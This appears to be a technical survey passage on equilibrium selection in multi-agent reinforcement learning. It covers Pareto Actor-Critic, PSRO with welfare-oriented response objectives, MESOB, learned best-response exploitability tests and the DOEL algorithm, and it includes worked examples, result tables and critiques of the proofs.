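Designers usually lower $\tau$ during training. If both hunters keep adjusting to each other as it falls, they hunt stag less and less often:

| Entropy coefficient $\tau$ | Probability of hunting stag |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 0.28 | 0.002% |

Mutual stag hunting becomes stable only when $\tau$ falls below about 0.28, and by then the hunters almost never try it. A large bonus makes a pair lose even a strong initial preference for Stag, which they would have kept without the bonus.

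The same thing happens in games with states. In Level-Based Foraging, a grid game, two agents must pick up food at the same moment. Both receive a reward of 1 if they succeed and a penalty of 0.6 if an attempt fails. Suppose both stand beside the food and the partner picks one of its five actions at random. Trying to pick up the food then has an expected immediate reward of $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = -0.28$. Doing something else has an expected immediate reward of $-0.12$, because the partner's attempts sometimes incur the penalty.

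### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues designed Pareto Actor-Critic to avoid this drift. Each agent assumes that the others will respond to its action in whatever way is best for it. The policy gradient for agent $i$ becomes

$$\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\,\big[\,Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}^+) - V_i(s)\,\big], \qquad a_{-i}^+ \in \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $o_i$ is everything the agent has observed so far. In the stag hunt, Stag is now worth 4 and Hare 3, however often the partner actually hunts stag, so both agents learn to play Stag. The critic needs the full state and everyone's actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

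Friend-Q makes the same optimistic assumption, which is justified in no-conflict games such as the stag hunt.

Optimism can also make the agents perform worse, because a critic that assumes ideal cooperation from the next step onwards overestimates returns. Christianos and colleagues therefore train the critic on several steps of real rewards followed by the optimistic estimate. In two-agent foraging, returns were close to the maximum of 1 with 2, 5 or 10 real steps, but much lower with one.

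They compared the method with seven others: friend-Q with neural networks, two actor-critic methods (MAPPO and MAA2C), and four methods that build a shared value from the agents' individual values (VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX). They trained each method five times per game.

| Game | Highest possible return | Pareto Actor-Critic | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, two agents | 11 | 11 | Friend-Q and QPLEX reached 11; MAPPO and MAA2C did not |
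| Climbing, three agents | 11 | 11 | Friend-Q reached 11; MAPPO and MAA2C did not |
| Penalty | 10 | 10 | QPLEX, MAPPO and MAA2C reached 10; friend-Q did not |
| Foraging, two agents | 1 | Close to 1 | None clearly above 0 |
| Foraging, three agents | 1 | Close to 1 | MAPPO about 0.6; friend-Q above 0 |
| Boulder Push | 1.35 | Highest of all the methods | VDN and QMIX sometimes coordinated |

In the two-agent Climbing game, the agents get 11 if both choose A, but −30 if one chooses A and the other B. Against a random partner, A averages about −6.3, while the safe action C averages about 3.7. In Boulder Push, two agents gain 0.1 each time they push a boulder together and lose 0.1 for pushing alone. Agents trained with Pareto Actor-Critic kept trying to push despite the penalties, so their returns were negative for the first half of training.

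Agents can reach the best outcome even when the actions it requires do badly on average against a random partner, as MAPPO and MAA2C did in the Penalty game. In this game, the agents get 10 if one plays A and the other C, −100 if both play A or both play C, and 2 if both play B. Against a random partner, A and C each average −30, while B averages about 0.7.

Friend-Q failed in this game because two outcomes tie for best. Christianos and colleagues say that Pareto Actor-Critic's policy network lets it settle on one of them. But the algorithm's objective values A and C equally, at 10, whatever the partner does, so the objective itself doesn't break the tie.

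All the games in the table give the agents one shared reward. To test agents with separate rewards, Christianos and colleagues used the 21 structurally different two-by-two no-conflict games. Pareto Actor-Critic and friend-Q found the best equilibrium in all 21 in every run. MAA2C and independent Q-learning did so consistently in 18, but 15 of the 21 have only one equilibrium. The evidence for separate rewards therefore comes from only a few very small games.

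The method also becomes expensive as agents are added. With ten agents and four actions each, an agent must consider $4^9 = 262{,}144$ combinations of the others' actions for each of its own. An extension called PACDCG approximates the joint value with a graph that has a node for each agent and an edge for each pair:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i) + \sum_{i<j} Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j).$$

Neural networks estimate the terms, and the nodes exchange messages to find a joint action with a high total value. For ten agents, each round of messages takes on the order of 2,500 operations, whereas an exhaustive search would check about a million joint actions.

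PACDCG works only with shared rewards, and its sum over pairs of agents cannot represent a reward that depends on three agents acting together. In three-agent Climbing, it settled on a worse equilibrium, and in three-agent foraging it reached about 0.6. Christianos and colleagues also ran it on StarCraft battles with seven and nine agents. Other algorithms can also solve those battles, which carry no penalty for failed coordination. The StarCraft results therefore show that PACDCG can handle more agents, but not that it selects better equilibria.

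### When agents prefer different equilibria

The optimistic assumption fails in chicken, where each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. With the payoffs from the section on recommendations and payments, an optimistic agent values Dare at 7 and Yield at 6, because it expects the other to yield in either case. Both agents learn to dare and get 0, which isn't an equilibrium because either could get 2 by yielding. In the prisoner's dilemma, optimistic agents both defect, because each expects the other to cooperate.

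If agents maximise total welfare instead of their own returns, they can settle on an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In chicken, for example, both would yield, for a total of 12, but either could gain 1 by daring instead.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* points out that much research on learning to cooperate uses games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate. Separate designers can therefore choose compatible policies relatively easily. In a bargaining game, two agents may both want to cooperate and still fail because they disagree about which deal is best.

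### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), can handle agents with conflicting interests. As *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains, the method treats each complete policy as one action in an enormous one-shot game but works with only a small part of that game. It repeats four steps:

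1. Simulate every combination of the policies found so far and record the average returns in a payoff table, called the empirical game.
2. Use a rule called a meta-strategy solver to choose a joint strategy from this table, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each agent, use deep reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible against the others' part of that joint strategy.
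4. Add the new policies to the table.

If the solver picks Nash equilibria and no agent can earn more by switching to a new policy, the agents are at an equilibrium of the full game. With neural networks, however, the search may fail to find a better policy that exists. The table also grows quickly. With 40 policies per agent, there are 1,600 combinations for two agents and 64,000 for three. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to make the method more efficient.

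Standard PSRO can discard high-welfare outcomes. In a small version of the traveler's dilemma, each of two agents names a number from 1 to 5. Both get one more than the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the agent with the higher number also pays 2 to the other. If each agent starts with only the policy of naming 5, PSRO proceeds as follows:

| Policies in the table | Equilibrium | Payoff to each agent | Best new response |
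|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/5 | 6 | 4, which pays 7 |
| 5, 4 | 4/4 | 5 | 3, which pays 6 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 3/3 | 4 | 2, which pays 5 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2/2 | 3 | 1, which pays 4 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/1 | 2 | None |

Total welfare falls from 12 to 4. This game has only one exact equilibrium, but a designer who tolerates a gain of 1 from deviating could have stopped at 5/5. In a game with several equilibria, the one PSRO finds depends on its initial policies and on the responses it happens to learn.

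Some solvers, such as one by Luke Marris and colleagues for coarse correlated equilibria, choose the highest-welfare equilibrium in the table. They cannot choose an outcome that requires a policy nobody has trained yet.

### Training new policies to raise welfare

Wang and Wellman (2024), in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, changed the objective for training new policies. Agent $i$ still responds to the other agent's current strategy, but its objective also includes the other agent's return. The solver keeps using the agents' true returns, so the new objective affects which policies enter the table but not what counts as an equilibrium.

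They tested this in a bargaining game in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide several kinds of items, and neither knows how much the other values them. A deal is worth less the longer it takes to reach, and each agent gets a fallback payoff if they never agree. In the table, $u_i$ is the return of the agent in training, $u_j$ is the other agent's return, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The solver picked a Nash equilibrium each time.

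| Objective for new policies | Formula | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | $u_i$ | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Nash product | $\alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)u_i u_j$ | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |
| Welfare | $\alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)u_j$ | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Equity | $\alpha u_i - (1-\alpha)\lvert u_i - u_j\rvert$ | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |

Adding the Nash product, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, raised total welfare by 51% and made both agents better off. The welfare objective raised the total by 38% but left agent 2 with 31% less than under standard PSRO. This objective worked best at $\alpha = 0.8$, even though it equals exactly half the total welfare at $\alpha = 0.5$.

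These gains came from finding new policies, not from choosing a better equilibrium among the same ones. The total of 12.68 was higher than every outcome, equilibrium or not, in the tables that five standard solvers produced. Both the Nash product and the welfare objective raised welfare with every solver Wang and Wellman tried.

An agent that trains partly for the other agent's benefit may overlook a selfish policy that would earn it more. To check, Wang and Wellman fixed each agent's strategy in turn and trained a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, to maximise the other agent's own return. The gains from deviating were on the order of 0.01, small compared with returns between 3 and 10. A stronger learner might still find a larger gain.

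They also tested the objectives in a cyber-security game with 100 network nodes, using a fixed set of 125 strategies. With standard PSRO, the defender averaged −56.67 and the attacker 27.50. With the welfare objective, the averages rose to −13.43 and 53.43. Both sides gained, but total welfare counts the attacker's gains as much as the defender's, which a designer may not want.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2023) builds bargaining theory into the solver instead. Its agents negotiated with people in the game Deal-or-No-Deal and achieved about as much social welfare as people did with one another.

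*Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, 2025) presents Ex²PSRO, a method that keeps the agent's own return as the main objective. It first trains an exploration policy to imitate high-welfare behaviour from earlier simulations, then rewards new policies for staying close to the exploration policy. Ex²PSRO needs no extra simulation and tended to find higher-welfare equilibria than standard PSRO in a bargaining game and a social dilemma.

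Other recent work improves how PSRO searches for an equilibrium. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, found that one variant approaches equilibrium faster if it trains new policies against subgame-perfect equilibria, whose threats are credible. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that solvers that use only the payoffs between policies already in the table can, in the worst case, severely slow progress towards equilibrium, even in zero-sum games.

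### Equilibrium and welfare as two objectives

A payoff table is impractical for thousands of agents. A mean-field game simplifies the problem by assuming that each agent responds only to the population's distribution of states and actions. One agent is too small to change this distribution, so a designer can study a single representative agent.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MESOB*, use this approach to trade off two objectives, welfare and exploitability. If everyone follows policy $\pi$ and $L_\pi$ is the resulting population behaviour, exploitability is

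$$\text{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \sum_s \mu_0(s)\,\big[J(s,\pi',L_\pi) - J(s,\pi,L_\pi)\big],$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the share of agents that start in state $s$. It is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium. Because it is an average, a small value can hide a large gain for a few agents. If 1% of them could each gain 1, exploitability would be only 0.01.

MESOB aims to minimise

$$-\lambda_1 W(\pi) + \lambda_2\,\text{Expl}(\pi),$$

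where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of welfare and equilibrium. The maximum inside exploitability makes this hard to optimise directly. Guo and colleagues therefore optimise the share of the population in each state taking each action at each time. They add penalties for shares that violate the transition rules and for errors in the calculation of best responses. If rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the population, gradient descent can then work on the whole problem.

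As $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ goes to zero, the solutions approach the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare, and as the ratio goes to infinity, they approach the welfare optimum that agents have the least incentive to deviate from. These theorems hold only for solutions close to the global minimum, but gradient descent may stop at a worse local minimum. MESOB also uses a known model of the game, so it is closer to planning than to learning from experience.

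In a simulated advertising auction, a publisher recommends bids to advertisers. Welfare is the average of the logarithms of three measures: clicks by shoppers, advertisers' return on spending and the publisher's revenue. Optimizing only for welfare instead of only for equilibrium raised this average by roughly 0.05, or 5% in the geometric mean of the three measures, but exploitability rose to about 0.12. The publisher gained and the advertisers lost. The experiment assumed that advertisers would follow the recommendations, which is less plausible the more they could gain by deviating.

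The trade-off can be much more favourable. In a prisoner's dilemma from *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), allowing exploitability to rise from 0 to 0.1 increases social welfare from 0.4 to 1.0.

Agents in a large population can converge to an equilibrium without achieving high welfare, even if they all share one reward. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a central agent that can observe only $k$ of many identical local agents at a time. The central agent and the local agents take turns learning a near-best response to each other. This method provably reaches a Nash equilibrium with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, so observing four times as many agents halves the error. But this equilibrium is a local optimum, and the two sides might reach a better one by changing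 their policies together.

### Testing an equilibrium with learned best responses

To test a joint policy exactly, a designer would compute each agent's best response and add up the gains:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_{-i}, \pi_i') - J_i(\pi)\Big].$$

Wang and Wellman call this sum "regret", while other papers divide it by the number of agents and call the result "exploitability". In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. If two agents' gains sum to 0.02, the larger gain is between 0.01 and 0.02.

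In large games, the maximum gain from deviating is too hard to compute exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use a learned best response instead. They freeze one agent's policy and train an opponent to exploit it, using a neural network and a tree search that has access to the frozen policy. Any policy the opponent learns is a real deviation, so its true return gives a lower bound on the maximum gain. A large gain therefore proves that the joint policy is far from equilibrium, but a small one doesn't prove that it is close, because training may have missed a better deviation.

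Timbers and colleagues measured how much this test misses in games where the exact answer is available. In a simplified version of two-player no-limit poker, they compared the test with local best response, a shallow search that relies on a hand-written poker rule. The figures are in big blinds per game.

| Policy under test | True NashConv | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
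| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned response found only 69% of the available gain against a policy that always calls, and the poker rule found only 65% against random play. Running several tests and keeping the largest gain is therefore safer than relying on one. The learned response also found weaknesses in versions of AlphaZero, a strong chess and Go program, that Timbers and colleagues had trained themselves.

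Playing two policies against each other is a weaker test than learning a best response. In Leduc poker, a small card game, a strong policy beat an actor-critic agent by 0.72 per game, but the agent's true NashConv was 4.78. A learned best response recovered 4.46 of that.

These experiments use two-agent zero-sum games. In other games, a designer must train a separate deviator for each agent and compare the deviator's return with the agent's original return.

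A designer can also train agents to minimise exploitability directly. *ApproxED* (2023) does this with learned best responses in games with continuous actions, where it outperformed earlier methods. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the maximum in the definition of exploitability makes gradient methods difficult to use. A welfare term like the one in MESOB is still necessary, because every equilibrium has an exploitability of zero and even perfect minimisation wouldn't favour those with high welfare.

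Testing is hardest when the designer has only recordings of past play and no simulator. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) adapt PSRO to this setting. They train several networks to predict the game's rewards and transitions, and treat disagreement about rewards as a sign that the recordings contain too little information. They then train new policies to maximise predicted return minus a penalty for this disagreement. Early in training, they also favour policies for which the networks agree about what would happen if the other agent deviated, since any test of an equilibrium depends on those predictions.

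With 500 to 2,000 recorded negotiations, Nguyen and Wellman's method tended to find joint policies that gave players less to gain by deviating than those found by earlier offline methods. They measured these gains in the real game, which a designer with only recordings could not do. Such a designer can rank candidate policies by how likely they are to be close to equilibrium, but generally cannot verify that any of them is an equilibrium.

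## Noisy selection rules in games with states

Unlike most neural-network methods, the noisy rules for one-shot games come with proofs of which outcome the agents will reach. Researchers have extended these rules to Markov games in two main ways. One runs a separate copy of a rule at every state, which keeps each search small but can miss the equilibrium with the highest total welfare. The other treats each agent's complete policy as one action, which avoids that mistake but means the agents must search a vast number of joint policies.

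### A copy of the rule at every state

In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues study games that last a fixed number of steps, $H$. For every state $s$ and step $h$, their algorithm stores a current joint action and any hidden variables the rule needs, such as the agents' moods. It then repeats two updates, working backwards from the last step:

1. The actor applies the one-shot rule once at each state, using the current estimates $Q_{i,h}(s,\cdot)$ as the agents' payoffs.
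2. The critic sets $V_{i,h}(s)$ to the average value of the joint actions that the actor has chosen there so far, and computes

$$Q_{i,h}(s,a) = r_{i,h}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s').$$

The theory of stochastic stability assumes fixed payoffs, but these estimates change while the rule is running. At the last step the payoffs are fixed, because $Q$ is the reward. The existing theory then gives the share of time the rule spends on each joint action, so the averages $V$ converge, and so do the payoffs one step earlier. Zhang and colleagues prove that a rule whose payoffs converge behaves in the long run as if it had used the limiting payoffs from the start. They repeat this argument, working backward to the first step.

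The theorem covers any rule that meets two conditions. For every mistake rate $\eta$ above zero, the rule must have a single long-run distribution that it approaches from any starting point. Each transition probability must also shrink like some power of $\eta$. As $\eta$ goes to zero, the agents play only joint actions that are stochastically stable in the one-shot game at each state, where the payoffs include the value of what the rule selects later.

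Zhang and colleagues draw these conclusions for three rules:

| Rule at each state | Stated outcome in the Markov game | Conditions on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | Highest potential | Markov potential game |
| Marden, Young and Pao | Highest total welfare | Interdependent at every state and step, whatever the agents do later |
| Pradelski and Young | Markov perfect equilibrium with the highest total welfare | The same, and such an equilibrium exists |

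A treasure hunt shows how the critic lets a selection rule account for future rewards. Two agents share all rewards and dig together twice at one of two sites. The first site gives a reward of 1 and then 0.5, while the second gives nothing and then 2. The first site has the higher immediate reward, but the critic assigns a value of 1.5 to starting there and 2 to starting at the second site. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, log-linear learning should therefore choose the second site about 300 times as often. In 100 simulated runs, the agents chose it almost all the time.

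Zhang and colleagues also simulated a stag hunt in which two hunters must both hunt stag for two steps to earn 3.75 each. Log-linear learning led them to hunt hare, and the rule of Marden, Young and Pao led them to hunt stag. Each run lasted only 10,000 iterations, which is short for the second rule. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $c = 2$, two content agents would go 500,000 iterations on average before either experimented. So either the simulation used a much higher rate of mistakes, or the result reflects where the first search happened to end.

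### When the best choice at each state is not the best overall

Zhang and colleagues call a Markov perfect equilibrium Pareto-optimal if no other has higher total welfare at any state or step. Some games have no such equilibrium. In the two-state example from the section on early algorithms, the equilibrium with the highest total from the start has agent 1 end the game with L, for payoffs of (2, 10). But that equilibrium requires the agents to settle for (1, 1) in the coordination game that follows R, where (3, 3) is also an equilibrium.

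The theorem's assumptions exclude this game, but only because agent 2 has no choice in the first state and so cannot affect agent 1 there. We can remove this obstacle by adding a button for agent 2 in the first state that lowers both agents' rewards by 0.1 when pressed, and by making L lead to a final state where each agent has such a button. Neither agent gains by pressing a button, so the equilibria and their welfare stay the same. But each agent can now affect the other at every state, whatever they plan to do later, and the game meets all the conditions in the last row of the table.

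| How the agents choose | Coordination game | First state | Total welfare | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pradelski and Young's rule at each state | (3, 3) | R | 6 | None |
| Marden, Young and Pao's rule at each state | (3, 3) | L | 12 | 1, for agent 1 |
| Best Markov perfect equilibrium from the start | (1, 1) | L | 12 | None |

The changed game is therefore a counterexample to the conclusion about Pradelski and Young's rule, though not to the general theorem. For the rule of Marden, Young and Pao, the proof uses Bellman's principle of optimality, which applies because maximising total welfare is a single planner's problem. Zhang and colleagues say the proof for Pradelski and Young's rule is almost the same. But the principle does not extend to maximising total welfare among equilibria, which is also why utilitarian correlated-Q can go wrong. The conclusion about Pradelski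 and Young's rule still holds in games such as the two-step stag hunt, where one equilibrium is best from every state.

### Learning the values from samples

The critic described above requires the transition probabilities. In a sample-based version, the agents play one episode per iteration from a randomly chosen state, following the current joint actions. For each combination of state, step and joint action, the critic averages the reward plus the estimated value of the next state over all visits. Zhang and colleagues prove the same theorem for this version, provided that every state can occur at every step and the rule keeps the agents trying every joint action.

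The mood-based rules lose much of their appeal in this framework because agents must see one another's actions and store a value for every joint action, whereas in a one-shot game an agent needs only its own payoffs. V-learning avoids both requirements but gives no control over which equilibrium the agents reach. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees are asymptotic, with no bound on the number of iterations or samples. The long waits between experiments, already present in one-shot games, now occur at every state.

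### One random bit per agent

Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning (DOEL), which Kiremitci and colleagues published in February 2026, compares whole policies by their returns from the starting state, so it would rank L, with a total of 12, above R in the two-state example. The agents try joint policies at random, and each sends one bit indicating whether it is content.

Suppose for now that each agent knows its return $J_i(\pi)$ from the joint policy on trial and the return from its best response. If agent $i$ could gain more than its tolerance $\varepsilon^i$ by switching, it sends 0. Otherwise it sends 1 with probability

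$$\xi^{\,w^i\left(C^i - g^i(J_i(\pi))\right)}$$

and 0 the rest of the time. Here $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that all agents share, $w^i$ and $g^i$ come from the formula for social welfare in the first section, and $C^i$ is at least as large as any value $g^i(J_i(\pi))$ can take. The higher an agent's return, the more likely it is to send 1.

The agents draw their random numbers independently, so the exponents add up, as in the rule of Marden, Young and Pao. With $C = \sum_i w^i C^i$,

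$$\Pr(\text{all send } 1 \mid \pi) = \xi^{\,C - SW(\pi)}$$

if $\pi$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and 0 if it is not. Since the agents try every joint policy equally often, the share of a joint policy among those that all agents endorse is

$$\Pr(\pi \mid \text{all send } 1) = \frac{\xi^{-SW(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} \xi^{-SW(\pi')}} = \frac{e^{\beta\, SW(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{\beta\, SW(\pi')}}, \qquad \beta = -\ln \xi,$$

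where the sums run over the ε-equilibria. The constant $C$ cancels out. The best equilibrium is therefore the one that the agents jointly endorse most often.

In the stag hunt from the first section, with $\xi = 0.1$, $C^i = 4$, equal weights and no tolerance, each agent gets 4 at Stag/Stag, so each sends 1 with probability $0.1^0 = 1$. At Hare/Hare each gets 3 and sends 1 with probability 0.1, so both send 1 in one of every 100 trials on average.

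| Joint policy | Can either agent gain by switching? | Chance that both send 1 | Expected endorsements in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag/Stag | No | 1 | 2,500 |
| Hare/Hare | No | 0.01 | 25 |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Stag/Stag receives 99% of the endorsements, whereas log-linear learning and the rule of Marden, Young and Pao select Hare/Hare in this game. DOEL doesn't need interdependence because its agents explore on a schedule instead of waiting for another agent to make them discontent.

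A larger $C^i$ makes endorsements rarer without changing their proportions. Setting both constants to 5 instead of 4 would cut the expected endorsements to 25 and 0.25, so an agent that doesn't know its highest possible return and chooses a large $C^i$ to be safe has to explore for longer.

In a 2025 paper on one-shot games, Kiremitci and colleagues compared exploration methods on a game with ten agents and two actions each. Even at the best mistake rate tested, agents using the rule of Marden, Young and Pao played the best joint action in a negligible share of 10 billion steps. Their average welfare was about 11% below the optimum.

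### Exploring in phases

In a Markov game, an agent cannot know its return from a joint policy after a single step. The agents therefore explore in phases of $K$ steps. At the start of a phase, each agent picks one of its deterministic stationary policies at random and follows it throughout the phase, except that at each step it takes a random action with a small probability $\nu$. These random actions let it learn the returns of its alternatives.

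Because the other agents also keep their policies fixed, the agent can use Q-learning or any other single-agent method to estimate the return of its chosen policy and of its best response. It sends its bit at the end of the phase. If all the bits are 1, each agent adds one to a counter for the policy it used.

The two versions of DOEL differ in when the agents explore:

- **Explore and commit.** After a fixed number of phases $\kappa$, each agent switches permanently to the policy with the highest count.
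- **Online.** Before phase $k$, each of the $n$ agents asks to explore with probability $\min\{1, c/(nk)\}$, where $c$ is a constant. If anyone asks, they all explore. Otherwise they all play their current favourites. Exploration becomes rarer but never stops.

Both versions assume that every bit reaches every agent. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) drops this assumption for one-shot games. Its agents pass time-stamped tables of recent bits to the neighbours they can currently reach, and use majority votes to fill gaps.

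### Why the best equilibrium must stand out

An agent counts only its own policies, because it cannot see what the others were playing. When endorsements are spread over several equilibria, agents can therefore commit to policies from different ones. Suppose the best equilibrium receives 40% of the endorsements and two others receive 30% each. If agent 1 uses the same policy in both of the 30% equilibria, it counts 60% for that policy and commits to it. Agent 2 may still commit to its part of the best equilibrium, and the combination could be worse than any of the three equilibria.

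The proofs therefore assume that a single equilibrium is best and that $\xi$ is small enough for it to receive more endorsements than all the others together. If $M$ joint policies pass the equilibrium test and the best has $\Delta$ more welfare than the runner-up, the condition is

$$\xi < (M+\delta)^{-1/\Delta}$$

for some $\delta$ above zero. In the stag hunt, $M = 2$ and $\Delta = 2$, so any $\xi$ below about 0.7 works. With 100 equilibria and a gap of 0.1, $\xi$ must be below $10^{-20}$. If the welfare of the best equilibrium is then just 1 below $C$, the agents endorse it less than once in $10^{20}$ trials. If the agents could see one another's actions, they could count joint policies and would not need a unique best equilibrium.

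Kiremitci and colleagues also assume that no joint policy narrowly passes or fails the equilibrium test, since a small estimation error could then change an agent's test result. Each phase must be long enough for accurate estimates, which require agents to visit the relevant states often enough.

### The regret bound

Under these assumptions, Kiremitci and colleagues prove for both versions that the expected regret after $T$ steps, measured against the best ε-equilibrium, is at most

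$$C_1 + C_2 \log T + \overline{C}\,\nu\,T,$$

with different constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ for each version.

The logarithm comes from the loss incurred while exploring. The chance that the agents commit to the wrong joint policy falls exponentially with the number of exploration phases, so a number of phases proportional to $\log T$ is enough to bring it below $1/T$. The expected loss from a wrong choice then stays bounded however long play lasts.

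The last term grows with time because the agents may commit to a joint policy that is slightly worse than the best one, and that loss recurs at every step. This can happen because each agent measures its returns during exploration, when its partners sometimes act at random, and the partners stop doing so after committing. If the agents care only about total welfare and skip the equilibrium test, they can set $\nu$ to zero, and the term disappears.

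Random actions can also change which joint policies pass the test. In the stag hunt, a partner that intends to hunt stag does so with probability $1 - \nu/2$, so hunting stag earns $4(1-\nu/2)$. When $\nu > 0.5$, this is less than 3 and nobody endorses Stag/Stag. The proof of the linear term compares welfare with and without random actions, and it holds only if $\nu$ is small enough that the best true equilibrium still passes the test.

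The constant $\overline{C}$ is large. For total welfare with equal weights, it is $4n\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. One of the simulations uses three agents, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0.15$. With these values, the bound allows a loss of $45\,r_{\max}$ per step, but the agents' total return cannot exceed $15\,r_{\max}$, so the bound gives no information about that simulation.

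### Simulations and scale

Kiremitci and colleagues tested DOEL on the small games mentioned in the first section, which have three agents, three states, three actions per agent and 19,683 deterministic joint policies. They averaged results over 50 runs for each setting.

In one test, the agents had unlimited tolerance and simply maximised welfare. The rewards were random, but Kiremitci and colleagues made sure that one joint policy was best and that at least one agent could do much better under another. After a million exploration phases of 200 steps each, welfare was close to the optimum. The online version improved more slowly and still explored in about 620,000 of its million phases.

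The other test required an equilibrium, with a tolerance of 0.001 and phases of 250 steps. The game had several pure equilibria, none of which maximised welfare overall. Welfare again rose towards that of the best equilibrium. Repeating both tests with the product of the agents' returns as the measure of welfare gave similar results.

A million phases allow about 50 trials of each joint policy. In the welfare test, $C^i$ was 50 and $\xi$ was about 0.79, so every 10 extra points of welfare made an endorsement ten times as likely. If the best joint policy gave each agent a return of 45, all three would endorse it about 3% of the time, or once or twice in 50 trials. But an agent's count for each of its 27 policies combines endorsements from many joint policies, so the agents can benefit from good outcomes reached with nearly the right policies.

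These simulations succeeded with far less exploration than the theorem requires. The proof requires every endorsement frequency to be accurate to within less than $1/(M|\Pi|)$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of joint policies. To meet this requirement even with only two equilibria, the agents in the second test would have to explore for more than 30 trillion steps before committing, but they explored for 250 million.

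That is still a lot of play for such a small game. It has only 81 combinations of state and joint action, so agents that pooled their observations and could visit any state at will could try each combination 1,000 times in about 81,000 steps. They could then compare all 19,683 joint policies on a computer. DOEL needs thousands of times more play because the agents share only one bit per phase.

With ten states instead of three, 50 trials of each joint policy would take about $10^{16}$ phases. Kiremitci and colleagues point out that an agent stores counts only for policies it has tried, which limits memory use but doesn't shorten the search. They suggest restricting the agents to a smaller family of policies, such as those with a few adjustable parameters, but the agents could then find only the best equilibrium within that family.

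### What pure policies leave out

DOEL considers only deterministic stationary policies, which may include no good equilibrium. In the keep-or-send game from the section on early algorithms, play starting from state 1 gives the following returns:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Returns | Total | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Send | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep | Keep | 4, 0 | 4 | 5 |
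| Send | Send | 0, 6.86 | 6.86 | 4 |
| Send | Keep | 9, 6 | 15 | 0.86 |

With no tolerance, only the first row is an equilibrium. It qualifies because play never reaches state 2, where agent 2 would be making a mistake by sending. A tolerance of 0.86 for agent 2 raises the best available total from 4 to 15. Agents that remember the past can achieve 15 with no tolerance by threatening punishment, but agents with stationary policies cannot make that threat.

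Random actions during exploration rule out even the first row, because agent 1 sometimes sends by accident and agent 2 then does better by keeping. With no tolerance and a small $\nu$, no joint policy in this game receives an endorsement, so the agents have no basis for choosing one.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, allow agents to randomise. Each agent holds a belief about the others' stationary policies and plays a slightly noisy best response to it. After each period of play, the agent tests this belief against what it has seen and replaces the belief if it fails. The agent also occasionally replaces a belief that passes, but less often when its expected return is high. As errors and replacements of passing beliefs become rare, the agents settle on approximate stationary equilibria.

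Wang and Wu's process selects equilibria that maximise the return of the worst-off agent rather than the total return, because a single agent can disrupt an equilibrium by replacing its belief, and the agent with the lowest return is the most likely to do so. Under the rule of Marden, Young and Pao, all agents must become content at once, so selection depends on the sum of their payoffs. In the two-state example, the worst-off agent gets 3 under R and 2 under L, so R ranks higher by the worst-off measure even though its total is lower.

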